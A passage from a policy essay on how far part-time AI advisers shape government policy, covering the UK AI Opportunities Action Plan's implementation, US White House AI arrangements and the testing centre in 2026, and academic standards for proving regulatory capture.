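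"Agree" often meant less than it seems, since for 13 of the 47 the government promised only to explore, consider or scope the idea. When Clifford asked for a government headhunting team to recruit elite researchers, for example, the government replied that two departments would "consider how this could be achieved". A year later it had a recruitment team with staff from X and Google DeepMind, so a vague reply did not always mean that officials would drop the idea.

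#### How much was already policy

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many recommendations repeated existing policy. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Government announces new AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) notes only that not everything in the plan was new. Based on the text of the government's reply, a rough minimum is 14 of the 50 recommendations, or 28%. For eight of these, either the recommendation or the reply was to extend or follow something that already existed. These eight cover the AI Research Resource (a group of public supercomputers), the Turing AI Fellowships, the AI Security Institute and its grants, three projects that digital teams in government had already begun, and the government's code for buying technology. The other six filled in details of the National Data Library, which Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto.

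The true figure is probably higher. In the foreword to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the technology secretary described planning reforms for data centres, a new skills agency and a digital centre of government as action the government had already taken. Several of the plan's recommendations depend on these measures. But extending a programme can be a real change if the extension is large enough.

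#### What the government has done

In January 2026 the UK government reported that it had met 38 of the 50 actions (*AI Opportunities Action Plan*, 2026 progress report). No later count appears to be public. Even if all 14 of the older policies were among the 38, Clifford might have influenced the other 24.

The government assessed its own progress, using a dashboard built by Number 10's data science team, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*. Feng Li, a professor at Bayes Business School, objected that the count measured activity, and wrote in *The AI Action Plan and Britain's Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth* (Li, 2026) that Britain would be leading the world if activity were success. For example, the government had designated five AI Growth Zones, areas where data centres get help with planning and power, by January 2026. Six months later,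 *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reported that some data centre projects faced waits of 15 years amid severe backlogs for grid connections.

The table applies the test to six parts of the plan. The last column is a judgement based on the public record, and an official who worked on the plan might disagree with it.

| Recommendation | Policy before the plan | Progress by January 2026 | Clifford's likely influence |
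|---|---|---|---|
| Expand the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030 | The resource existed, but Labour had shelved money for expanding it | 21 exaflops of a 420-exaflop target | Large |
| Create AI Growth Zones | Planning reforms for data centres under way | Five zones designated | Moderate |
| Six recommendations on the National Data Library | A manifesto promise | Over £100 million and guidelines for releasing data | Small |
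| Keep supporting the AI Security Institute | In place since 2023 | £240 million in the 2025 spending review | Small |
| Reform copyright law for AI training | Unsettled for years | A consultation, but no reform | None so far |
| Create a unit to give Britain a stake in leading AI companies | No obvious equivalent | A unit with up to £500 million | Large |

The computing recommendation is the best evidence of Clifford's influence. In August 2024, while he was writing the plan, the new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, including £500 million for the AI Research Resource. Five months later it reversed its position, as he had recommended, and committed to expanding the resource twentyfold. This evidence is not conclusive, because ministers may have been waiting for his plan before deciding, and universities and companies had also complained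 about the cuts.

The infographic version of the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) reports a rise in computing capacity from 2 to 21 exaflops (a measure of computing speed) between 2024 and 2025. Nearly all of that came from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that the Conservative government had ordered in 2023. To reach 420 exaflops by 2030, capacity would have to grow by about 82% a year for five years. The first official evaluation of the resource covers its set-up and initial operation (Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*), so it comes too early to judge the expansion.

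Copyright reform shows the limits of an adviser's influence. Clifford persuaded the prime minister to endorse his plan, but he could not make authors accept its proposal to reform copyright for AI training, and well-known musicians and writers campaigned against it. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) found that the government had done no work on that reform and had met only half of the plan's recommendations on regulation.

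Some of his recommendations led to more advisers. The government appointed eight AI "sector champions" from industry, as he had proposed, and in June 2026 they published their plans for spreading AI in the Cabinet Office's *AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026). His plan also led to a new unit for investing in British AI companies, chaired by James Wise, a venture capitalist at Balderton Capital.

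### What career officials hold

Career officials control the wording of most policies. Clifford recommended that all government instructions to regulators include a focus on safe AI innovation. In its reply, the government limited this to cases "where legislation requires/allows for such guidance to be issued". This limit, which probably reflects legal advice, means the recommendation applies only to some regulators. Officials in Brussels similarly dropped wellbeing from the AI Act because they thought it too vague for a law.

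American officials also keep control of the text of rules when they ask outsiders for comments. Agencies have to publish most proposed rules, invite written comments and consider them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises research by Love on 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. Agencies did not change the binding text in about two-thirds of the places where they cited a comment. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to protect their rules in court while keeping their own policy.

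Officials and finance ministers also decide whether to fund advisers' proposals. Clifford asked for more funding for regulators and for research on AI safety, and the government replied that departments would raise both in the next spending review. The Treasury then weighs each request against schools, hospitals and defence, and an adviser who works a few days a week is seldom present. Companies can also have some influence over funding. In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £100 million for a laboratory to detect biological threats with AI. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, although the credits will cost the companies less than their face value.

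Career officials also stay longer than part-time advisers. As the prime minister's adviser, Clifford worked with the AI Opportunities Unit, a team of officials in the technology department, according to the Kennedy Trust's *Harnessing the power of AI*. He left after about six months, and the department kept carrying out the plan. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and broke up the department, but the October package still gave another £120 million to the AI Security Institute and £60 million to the fund for British AI companies. Cavanaugh and Singer point out that Burnham inherited institutions that both Conservative and Labour governments had built.

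Long-serving officials can be slow to notice that a technology has changed, and few of them can put a new idea directly to the prime minister. Clifford had that access, and could advise ministers across several departments. An adviser with a leader's attention can settle in one meeting a question that officials have discussed for a year. This influence is greatest over decisions that a leader can take alone, such as announcing a new unit or relaxing an export rule, and weakest over those that need legislation.

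The government can fail to pass laws even when it has promised them itself. In its reply to Clifford, it said it would consult on a law covering the most powerful models and that it intended to put the AI Security Institute on a statutory footing, though Clifford had asked only for continued support for the institute. Almost two years later, the institute still has no legal power to make companies hand over models.

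### Advisers as a source of legitimacy

Governments sometimes appoint advisers after they have decided what to do. Christina Boswell, a political scientist, argued in *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009) that governments use experts to solve problems, but also to make an organisation look competent or to support a position it already holds. On this view, an adviser's main contribution is their reputation.

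The Action Plan fits this view quite well. Starmer wanted economic growth, picked an investor known to be optimistic about AI, and endorsed his whole plan on the day it came out. But the same facts also fit a very persuasive adviser. The reversal on computing is harder to explain as a search for legitimacy, because a government that only wanted support for its existing policy would not have asked for a report that contradicted it. Legitimacy better explains the data library, because Labour had already promised one.

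Gold (2026), in *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems*, similarly described Trump's September 2026 announcement that he would appoint an AI czar as an attempt to smooth over bad publicity for the industry. The White House responds to such criticism by saying that the advice is real. Its spokesman Kush Desai told Basu that Trump had long consulted many different experts, and that his direct contact with technology leaders had helped to widen America's lead.

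Advisers who provide legitimacy have some power, since a government that needs their endorsement has a reason to keep them happy. Members of the EU's expert group used this power when they threatened to resign over the wording of its ethics guidelines. A lone adviser can do the same only if people would notice the resignation and draw conclusions from it.

### How the balance shifted in the United States in 2026

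In 2025 David Sacks, an investor, led the White House's work on AI part-time. By the end of 2026 a full-time official had the job. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, leads it with him (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Chamath Palihapitiya, an investor who hosts the *All-In* podcast with Sacks, had been mentioned as a possible AI czar.

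Clayton's appointment removes one problem, because a full-time intelligence director can't also be a partner in a venture capital firm, but it doesn't give career officials more power. Like the other leaders of the task force, Clayton is a political appointee chosen by Trump. He has several other duties and will need technical advice from others. The task force has promised to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump has also commissioned a report on AI risks from his science council, most of whose members are technology executives or investors.

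The government has its own technical staff at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a Commerce Department division that tests AI models and is the American counterpart of the UK's AI Security Institute. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes it as weak. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now also its acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely models perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

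Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, so outsiders can't check the details. Similarly, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier.

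Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others argue that a small, underfunded office might get more money and attention if it were closer to the president. Both could happen. A tester with access to the president can do more about a dangerous model than one whose report nobody reads, but if the report stays secret, the public loses a way to check the government.

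The informality of the arrangement can weaken accountability. When an official reports formally to a manager, Congress knows whom to question about a decision. If the centre's staff take instructions from the White House while their department remains formally responsible, the White House and the department can each blame the other. Part-time advisers have always raised this problem, and it now applies to some of the government's own experts.

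Kratsios also links the testers to the part-time advisers, because he co-chairs the science council with Sacks. One council member runs Meta and another co-founded Google, and the centre might test both companies' models. Nothing suggests that Kratsios has passed on a test result or asked for a different one, but he can decide how much weight the White House gives to the testers and to the executives.

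### What it takes to prove capture

Critics of part-time advisers often say that industry has captured AI policy. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as capture. *Law Proofing the Future* quotes a broad definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which includes any process by which special interests influence what the state does. By that definition, nearly every government has been captured, since a successful campaign by a patients' charity would also count.

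Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a much higher standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), a collection of studies that they edited. For them, capture means that industry has, through its own intent and action, repeatedly turned regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Someone who alleges capture has to do three things:

1. Say what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute.
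2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry intended this and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

They also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, in which regulation still does some good but less than it should. Carpenter has pointed out that a rule that suits an industry does not by itself prove capture. For example, a chip company and the public might both gain from cheaper electricity.

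Of these cases, the 90-day review of AI models comes closest to providing this kind of proof. Policy moved in the industry's direction, from 90 days to a voluntary scheme with at most 30, and Trump made the change after company leaders argued for it. But the case lacks proof that the change went against the public interest. An accuser would need evidence that government testers could find dangerous abilities in 90 days that they would miss in 30, and that this was worth the delay. Trump also already favoured light regulation, so he might have shortened the review without hearing from Sacks. Finally, the change was a single decision, and Carpenter and Moss ask for a pattern.

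Later the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. This does not fit a simple story of industry capture, because an industry that controlled the government would be unlikely to want such a withdrawal, although Anthropic's competitors may have minded it less.

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, 10 mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. Seven mentioned the status of people in the industry, and seven mentioned influence through the media. These counts show where a small group of experts think the influence lies, not how strong it is. Part-time advisers also seem to matter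 most at the agenda-setting stage, which leaves the fewest records.

Tran and colleagues studied public comments, a channel that does leave records. They collected 2,664 comments on 40 US government consultations about AI and extracted the evidence each one cited. They found little sign in the comments that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information, as some scholars worry they do. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters once the researchers allowed for comment length, and universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The researchers interpret these differences using Pielke's roles of the issue advocate, who narrows the choices, and the honest broker, who widens them.

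The finding is reassuring about consultations, but a company that can speak directly to the president has less need to write a well-referenced comment. The researchers could not measure private advice. They measured evidence by counting cited sources, so a company that described its own unpublished tests without citing anything would seem to have supplied none. Their result is compatible with companies having little influence or having it outside consultations.

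Some writers think the fear of capture by AI companies is exaggerated. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that would protect them from competitors. It adds that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, whose work AI threatens, could also capture a central regulator. This is a good reply to the worry that large AI companies want licences to keep out small ones. It does not answer the main concern of Wei's interviewees, who feared that industry influence would weaken regulation or prevent it. An adviser can do this by persuading a leader to drop a rule, and no consultation would record it.
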